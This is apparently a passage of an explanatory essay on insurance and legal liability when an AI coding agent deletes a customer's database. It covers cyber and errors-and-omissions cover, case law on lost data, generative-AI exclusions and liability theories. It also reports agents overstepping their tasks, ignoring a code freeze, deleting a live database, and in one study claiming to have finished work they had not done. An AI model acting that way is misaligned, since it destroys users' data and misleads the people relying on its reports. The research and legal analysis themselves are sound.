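A business can lose its cover if it gave a false answer on its insurance application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had misdescribed its login security, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. Insurers often ask about backups too. The invented business had no independent backup, so it could lose its cover if it had told its insurer that it had one. English law is more lenient when the mistake was neither deliberate nor reckless. Under the Insurance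 Act 2015, an insurer that would have charged twice the premium had it known the truth can pay only half the claim.

### How much of the $200,000 would a cyber policy pay?

Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025) covers a small English local authority for up to £250,000 in total. The council bears the first £1,000 of any lost income, and there is an eight-hour waiting period. It pays no excess on the cost of recovering data.

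Suppose the business has the same terms in dollars, and its policy covers accidental system failures. Its site is down for 72 hours and loses $1,250 an hour, or $90,000 in all. If the insurer doesn't pay for the first eight hours, it deducts $10,000 for the waiting period and another $1,000 for the business's share:

| Part of the loss | Amount | Policy that covers system failure | Policy that covers only attacks |
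|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the database | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Missed revenue | $90,000 | $79,000 | $0 |
| Owed to customers | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $200,000 | $99,000 | $0 |

The missed-revenue row assumes, as before, that the business avoided no costs during the outage.

The customers' $90,000 is the hardest part to claim. Cyber policies usually cover claims by outsiders over a breach of privacy or security, and many exclude refunds and penalties that the business promised in its contracts.

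A policy may also set a lower limit for accidental failures than for attacks. A sample policy from Tokio Marine HCC (2026) has separate limits for "malicious" and "operational" system failure, and another for data recovery. If the business had a $50,000 limit for operational failure, the total payment would fall from $99,000 to $70,000.

### Claims by clients, and the vendor's own cover

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, covers claims that the policyholder's services were faulty. It matters most to a freelancer whose agent deletes a client's database, who may owe $200,000 on a $3,000 job. The policy normally pays for the freelancer's legal defence as well as any damages. Careless use of an agent is the kind of mistake this insurance is meant to cover, unless the policy excludes AI.

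The invented business could use the same kind of policy for its customers' claims. If it again paid the first $1,000, the insurer could pay up to $89,000. After that and the cyber payment, the business would bear $12,000 of its $200,000 loss. But the professional policy may also exclude refunds, and might cover only customers who suffered a loss because of the business's negligence.

Tool vendors and model providers buy similar insurance for claims by their own customers. Compaq sought coverage under its technology errors and omissions policy, among others, after customers sued over corrupted and destroyed data, according to a Minnesota Court of Appeals decision. Such a policy pays what the vendor legally owes. If a court upholds the $480 cap, a vendor with $50 million of insurance still owes the business at most $480. The insurance can pay a victim more if a court sets the cap aside or if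 the victim has no contract with the vendor.

### Is lost data a physical loss?

Before cyber insurance was common, businesses claimed for lost data under property and general liability policies. These policies typically required physical loss or damage, and courts disagreed about whether lost data qualified.

In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power cut at a computer distributor wiped custom settings from its machines' memory. The machines still worked, and the insurer argued that they had not been physically damaged. The Arizona federal court answered that physical damage includes "loss of access, loss of use and loss of functionality" (quoted in Samson, *American Guarantee & Liability Insurance Co. v. Ingram Micro, Inc*). It called the insurer's narrower reading "archaic".

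In the case closest to a coding agent's mistake, the court sided with the insurer. An insurance agency in *Ward Ins. v. Employers Ins* (California Court of Appeal, 2003) was updating its customer database when an operator accidentally pressed the delete key. The agency claimed $53,586.83 for restoring the data and $209,442.80 for lost income, but its insurer paid only $5,000. The court held that the policy covered the data only if there was a physical loss, and that the agency had lost information, which has no material existence, while the disk that stored it was undamaged. The agency could not recover the lost income for the same reason.

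In *America Online, Incorporated v. St. Paul Mercury Insurance Company* (2003), the Fourth Circuit held that AOL's liability insurer did not have to defend it against customers who said its Version 5.0 software had crashed their computers and destroyed data. AOL argued that data is tangible because it consists of magnetic particles. The court disagreed and compared the damage to forgetting a lock's combination, which makes the lock useless but does not physically damage it. The policy did cover the loss of use of undamaged property, but not when the policyholder's own faulty product caused that loss. A coding agent's vendor would face the same two problems under similar wording.

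Courts disagree about whether insurance covers lost data, largely because policy wording differs. *Physical Loss to Tangible Property?* (Love and Ketchen, 2010) found that courts generally accepted lost data as a physical loss under property policies but not as damage to "tangible property" under liability policies. One Texas court reasoned that electronic records must be capable of physical loss because the property policy expressly covered them. A federal court in Maryland later ruled for a ransomware victim on similar grounds, according to Carlton Fields. But Ohio's highest court found no direct physical loss to software in another ransomware case (PropertyCasualty360, 2023).

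Insurers began to exclude data loss from general liability policies while courts still disagreed about whether those policies covered it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policies that many American insurers use. Its 2001 general liability policy stated that "electronic data is not tangible property", according to Insurance Practice's *Section 10.7 Property Damage Liability* (2015). ISO added a separate exclusion for lost data in December 2004, according to Malecki's *Electronic data exclusion*. Businesses can buy back some of this cover through another ISO form, described in PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015).

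ISO's *Building and Personal Property Coverage Form* (2007) covers the cost of restoring data up to $2,500 a year, but a business whose data a coding agent deleted would probably not get even that. The form covers damage from harmful code "designed to damage or destroy" a system, which does not describe a coding agent. It also excludes manipulation of the system by an employee or by a contractor hired to work on it. The business might argue that an agent is neither an employee nor a contractor, but it would still need to identify a covered cause for the deletion.

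### The generative AI exclusions

In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to policies for products and completed work and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

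ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, includes in its definition any machine-based system that is trained on data and can create text or code, which plainly covers the model in a coding agent. But the exclusions change little for a deleted database, because standard general liability policies already excluded lost data. They matter more when a command has physical effects. If an agent switched off a client's cold store and the food spoiled, a general liability policy might cover the food, but probably not with CG 40 47 attached.

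In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how broadly the exclusions apply. Many American courts require only a loose causal connection to find that a loss "arises out of" something, but they also tend to interpret exclusions narrowly. Suppose an agent wrote the cold-store script, and an engineer checked it and ran it a month later. The insurer would say the loss arose out of AI-written code, while the engineer's employer would blame the engineer's review.

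Lyons also explains that insurers are worried because they have few past losses from which to set a price, and because one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once. The $HOME fault in Codex, for example, affected several users within days.

It is unclear how many policies contain the exclusions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. The evidence does not establish the claim in that title, because the count behind it is of regulatory filings, not policies. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 2,369 filings in force by the end of July, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). That count doesn't show how widely the exclusion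 is used, since an insurer could file in every state and attach it to few policies, or file once and attach it to thousands. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do.

Exclusions in professional liability policies are a greater threat to developers, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that these are spreading too. Policyholder Pulse quotes an exclusion from the insurer Hamilton for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. If the freelancer's policy contained that phrase, the freelancer would struggle to argue that it covered a deletion by a coding agent.

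### Policies written for AI failures

When insurers first excluded cyber losses from general policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. But Rosanes reports that in August no "admitted" policy (one sold under state-regulated forms and rates) was available to replace the cover that AI exclusions remove. Specialist insurers sell AI cover outside that system.

In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected. That condition suits a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent better than it suits a coding agent, because an agent that deletes one database in 10,000 sessions may be performing as expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties its insurance to an audit of the agent against the company's own safety standard.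 This is more practical for a vendor than for a small business that pays $40 a month for an agent and cannot audit it. For such a business, a cyber policy that covers accidental system failure and has no AI exclusion is probably more realistic.

### Can the insurer sue the vendor?

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take its customer's place and sue whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. The insurer's claim is subject to the same limits and defenses as the customer's. If the invented business could recover only $480 from the vendor, an insurer that paid it $99,000 could recover no more than that. If the insurer sued for negligence, the business's share of the blame would also reduce the insurer's recovery.

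The insurer can challenge the cap on the same grounds as the business, such as gross negligence, and can better afford the lawsuit. If one fault harmed many of the insurer's customers, it could also use much of the same evidence in each claim. It might prefer to sue the model provider or the host if no contract limits their liability.

The freelancer is more exposed than any vendor. If the client's insurer pays $99,000 and the freelancer's contract has no liability cap, the insurer can try to recover the whole sum from the freelancer. A freelancer can ask for a waiver of subrogation, in which the client gives up its insurer's right to sue the freelancer. The client should check its policy before agreeing, but many policies allow such a waiver if the client signs it before the loss. A liability cap accepted before the loss is normally safe for the same reason.

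Giving up a claim after the loss is much riskier. Suppose the vendor offers the business a $40 refund for a promise not to sue. If the business accepts without asking its insurer, it may eliminate the insurer's claim against the vendor, and the insurer could refuse to pay some or all of the $99,000.

The business and its insurer may also compete for the same money. Suppose the insurer has paid $99,000, the business still has $101,000 of uninsured loss, and they recover $120,000 from the host and the model provider. Many American states follow the "made whole" rule, under which the business would take its $101,000 first and the insurer would get the remaining $19,000. If the policy validly gives the insurer priority, the insurer takes back its $99,000 first and the business gets $21,000.

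## Who should bear the loss?

In the invented case, current law and standard contracts would leave most of the $200,000 loss with the business unless it had broad insurance. Scholars disagree about whether that is a good result. Some would make AI agents legal persons, so that the agent could owe the money. Shruti Rajagopalan rejects that idea in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can question, prosecute and replace, but sometimes nobody fills that role for an AI agent. An agent would also need money of its own before a victim could collect anything. These objections leave the people and companies around the agent to bear the loss.

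### The case against the developer

Some programmers had little sympathy for PocketOS, asking why its token could delete a live database and why the company had no recent copy of the data outside Railway. On this view, everyone knows that coding agents make mistakes, so whoever connects one to a live system should answer for the result. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* likewise partly attributes the loss to the decision to give an agent access to production. The developer also has the most control over the agent once it is running. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the power to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably amounts to legal control of it.

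The developer can also easily reduce the risk. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and recorded whether the agents did anything beyond the task. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did so 17.1 percent of the time when the researchers removed that passage from the same tasks.

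But the same experiment shows how much depends on the vendor. OpenHands, a tool that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the model, while Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 percent. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the tool it ran in. Agents also sometimes fail to follow clear instructions, as happened with Lemkin's code freeze. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and found that the model had failed to follow the user's instructions in 56 of them.

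Other programmers blamed the companies that PocketOS had trusted, and the technology site Botcrawl argued that neither side should carry all the blame. Jurors might also divide the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases. In one case, an AI system deleted business data whose owner had ignored two emails recommending backups. On average, participants assigned 41.2 percent of the fault to the owner and split the rest between the company that deployed the system and the person using it.

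### The case for strict liability

Advocates of strict liability would make the tool vendor or model provider pay even if it was careful. These companies can measure how often their agents destroy data, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and a single update can protect every customer. They can also spread the cost of losses. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public.

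Suppose that each year one subscriber in 1,000 loses $200,000. Full compensation would cost the vendor $200 per subscriber, which would raise the annual price from $480 to $680. Without compensation, each subscriber runs a small risk of a loss that could put it out of business.

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected fit fairly well with Anat Lior's view that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. The model was a factor in 168 reports, the tool in 218, and the user's review of proposed actions in 105, with some reports counted more than once. But people who complain online may describe the agent's mistakes more readily than their own.

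The researchers also built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less attention from the user. That suggests better tools could prevent many losses with little downside, though this file system protects files on the user's own machine, not a database on a host's servers.

Full compensation would weaken the customer's reason to keep a backup, a problem Herbosch sees in strict liability generally. To preserve that reason, courts could reduce the award when the customer was careless. The price increase is harder to defend, because the vendor cannot see what each database is worth and would charge a hobbyist with $500 of data the same extra $200 as a retailer. The vendor could sell hobbyists a cheaper plan that blocks access to live systems, but only if the tool can recognise a live system.

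### The case for negligence

Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI they see as useful, though the courts could be wrong. But he also told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

Herbosch makes a fuller case for keeping existing tort law, arguing that AI agents resemble traditional products more closely than many scholars assume. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. Herbosch therefore concludes that the law needs targeted refinements, not a new system.

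Those refinements include a good deal of strict liability, which Herbosch favours for makers of highly complex systems, such as self-driving cars, and for harm to people who never chose to rely on AI. Someone who chooses to use an agent would owe a duty of care that rises with the information the maker provides. In the invented case, the business's customers would have a claim against both the vendor and the business. The business's own claim against the vendor would shrink if the vendor had explained the risk clearly, but a vague warning would reduce it only slightly.

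Herbosch also warns against making companies pay for all the harm when much of the benefit goes to other people. That argument applies better to self-driving cars, which may protect other road users, than to coding agents, which mostly benefit paying customers.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that AI programs do not have intentions as people do. A company could therefore use a program to escape liability that depends on intention. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts apply objective standards to the people and companies responsible for the program. This would change little for the invented business, because neither negligence nor breach of contract requires intention. It could matter much more to a stranger whose database the agent deletes, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access.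 Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, instead propose a set of factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

A vendor might also argue that it could not have foreseen how the agent would go wrong. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injury, argues that AI makers should not escape negligence claims just because the path to the harm was new or obscure. If courts applied the same reasoning to lost data, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that nobody had predicted the misread home directory.

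Under negligence, juries also divide the blame, and they may do so in ways that hurt victims. About 36 percent of the mock jurors put some fault on the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Many participants had raised everyone else's share in proportion, but in about a quarter of the responses the victim or user received more blame than that would explain.

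Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly, so that a victim could collect the whole award from whichever of them can pay. They acknowledge that this would not help if the jury had shifted the AI's share of the fault to the victim.

### Tracing the agent's choices

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an AI system's autonomy can hide the human choices behind its actions. They would have courts use how the system pursues goals as a substitute for intent, how it predicts outcomes as a substitute for foresight, and what safeguards it has as a substitute for a standard of care. A graph of the links between people, companies and AI systems would then help courts divide the blame.

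In the PocketOS case, a court might ask why the agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a volume, why it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and why nothing stopped the request. The answers would involve choices made by the model provider, the tool vendor, the host and PocketOS itself. Asking these questions organises the evidence well, but the court would still have to decide how much weight to give each party's choices.

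*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts from the premise that some agents behave unpredictably, change as they interact with the user, and adapt to new situations. When this makes it impossible to separate the human's contribution from the machine's, the paper proposes replacing the search for a cause with strict or no-fault compensation schemes for particular businesses or sectors. The argument is stronger when several agents have altered the same database over months than when a single command deletes data, because logs can show who supplied the token for that command and which safeguards were missing.

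*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of its actions. Whoever controls the layer that failed would be liable. This would help a victim identify defendants, but it would not settle a case like PocketOS, in which the model issued a bad command, the tool didn't block it and the host carried it out immediately.

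### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

*Delegation Rights* (2026) would place responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The vendor would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority, the host for careless interface security, and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. The proposal resembles the older idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" in legal economics.

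Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, propose that a court ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Unlike the Hand formula, this test does not require the court to decide whether a particular precaution was worth its cost.

Suppose 10,000 businesses like the one in the invented case use the same agent and host, and the agent deletes ten of their databases each year. At $200,000 per deletion, the losses total $2 million a year. Each business could buy an independent backup for $120 a year, which would save $180,000 per deletion. The vendor could add a confirmation prompt that stops three quarters of the deletions, at a total cost of $100,000 a year, including the time customers spend reading it. The host could delay all deletions by 48 hours for $150,000 a year, which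 would save $180,000 in each of the eight cases a year that customers notice in time.

| Precaution | Who can take it | Annual cost | Loss avoided | Cost per dollar of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent backups | The businesses | $1,200,000 | $1,800,000 | 67 cents |
| Confirmation prompt | The tool vendor | $100,000 | $1,500,000 | 7 cents |
| 48-hour delay | The host | $150,000 | $1,440,000 | 10 cents |

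On these figures, the vendor is the cheapest cost avoider, although each precaution would be worth taking on its own. If the vendor and the host both act, they spend $250,000 and cut the loss from $2 million to $140,000. Backups would then cost far more than the remaining loss, though businesses also need them against other risks, such as fires and hackers.

The cheapest avoider depends on the precaution. If the agent sends its deletions as web requests and the prompt catches only one in five, the prompt avoids just $400,000 in losses, at a cost of 25 cents per dollar avoided, and the host becomes the cheapest avoider. If each business could spend $5 of an employee's time creating a narrower token that prevents nine deletions in ten, the businesses would be the cheapest avoiders, because they would spend $50,000 in total to avoid $1.8 million in losses, or less than 3 cents per dollar. They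 could do this only if the host offered such a token and explained it clearly.

Who should bear the loss depends on what each side knows as well as on what precautions cost. A business that thinks its annual risk of data loss is one in 10,000, when it is really one in 1,000, will value a backup at $18 a year instead of $180 and refuse to pay $120 for it. The vendor is better placed to know the true rate, but only the business knows whether its database is worth $200,000 or $500. This favours making the vendor pay if it hid or never measured the failure rate, and leaving more of the loss with a business that knew the rate and still left valuable data unprotected.

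### Compulsory insurance

A liability rule does little for a victim if the liable party can't pay. Herbosch suggests that mandatory insurance could spread some of the harm across society, and *Delegation Rights* would allow a requirement that providers of high-risk agents buy insurance or post a bond before certification.

In the example above, a strictly liable vendor would face claims of about $2 million a year without the prompt and $500,000 with it. An insurer that based its premiums on these figures would give the vendor a strong reason to add the prompt. But insurers would struggle to estimate them, and compulsory insurance would do little for the business while the vendor's $480 cap remained valid.

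### What the disagreement depends on

No public source appears to report how often coding agents destroy data in ordinary work. The rate matters because strict liability would add $200 a year to the subscription if one customer in 1,000 suffered the $200,000 loss each year, but only $2 if one in 100,000 did.

Benchmarks don't give a rate of destructive incidents because they measure a broader range of behaviour. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of file-management tasks, but most of these changes may be harmless. Qu and colleagues counted any step outside the task, including reading sensitive files, in scenarios that gave the agent an opportunity to overstep. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, describes theirs as the only earlier one to measure this behaviour. The 290 public reports can't give a rate either, because nobody knows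 how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that users cannot give informed approval because prompts show them the command but not its effect on their files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports and uninformative prompts to 31.

Users may also be unable to rely on what the agent tells them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tested agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported completing a task when it had not. But users will find it harder to plead ignorance as these failures become well known. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that negligence claims against users will become more relevant for that reason.

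**Whether contracts can price the risk.** Herbosch argues that well-informed customers would choose safer agents and so reward the companies that made them. But a company can't fully inform customers about an agent whose behavior it can't fully predict. Standard contracts also give little sign that vendors price the risk for each customer, since Cursor and Anthropic base their liability caps mainly on fees, regardless of what the agent can access. Large customers can negotiate their terms. No study appears to show whether vendors whose agents cause fewer deletions charge more or attract more business.

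Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint and several liability could slow innovation by smaller companies. They believe better safeguards would justify this, but their experiment didn't test whether liability slows innovation or improves safeguards. A small vendor that had to pay the $120,000 negligence award in the invented case alone would need the revenue from 250 annual subscriptions to cover it.

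Open models are harder to fit into these proposals because anyone can download them and the maker may earn nothing from their use. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The usual argument that the maker can fix a fault for everyone fails because the maker cannot update copies that other people control. Strict liability might discourage companies from publishing models, while a full exemption would leave more of the loss with whoever built or ran the agent. The EU's new rules exempt non-commercial open-source software, but they have not yet taken effect, so there is no evidence of how they affect open models.
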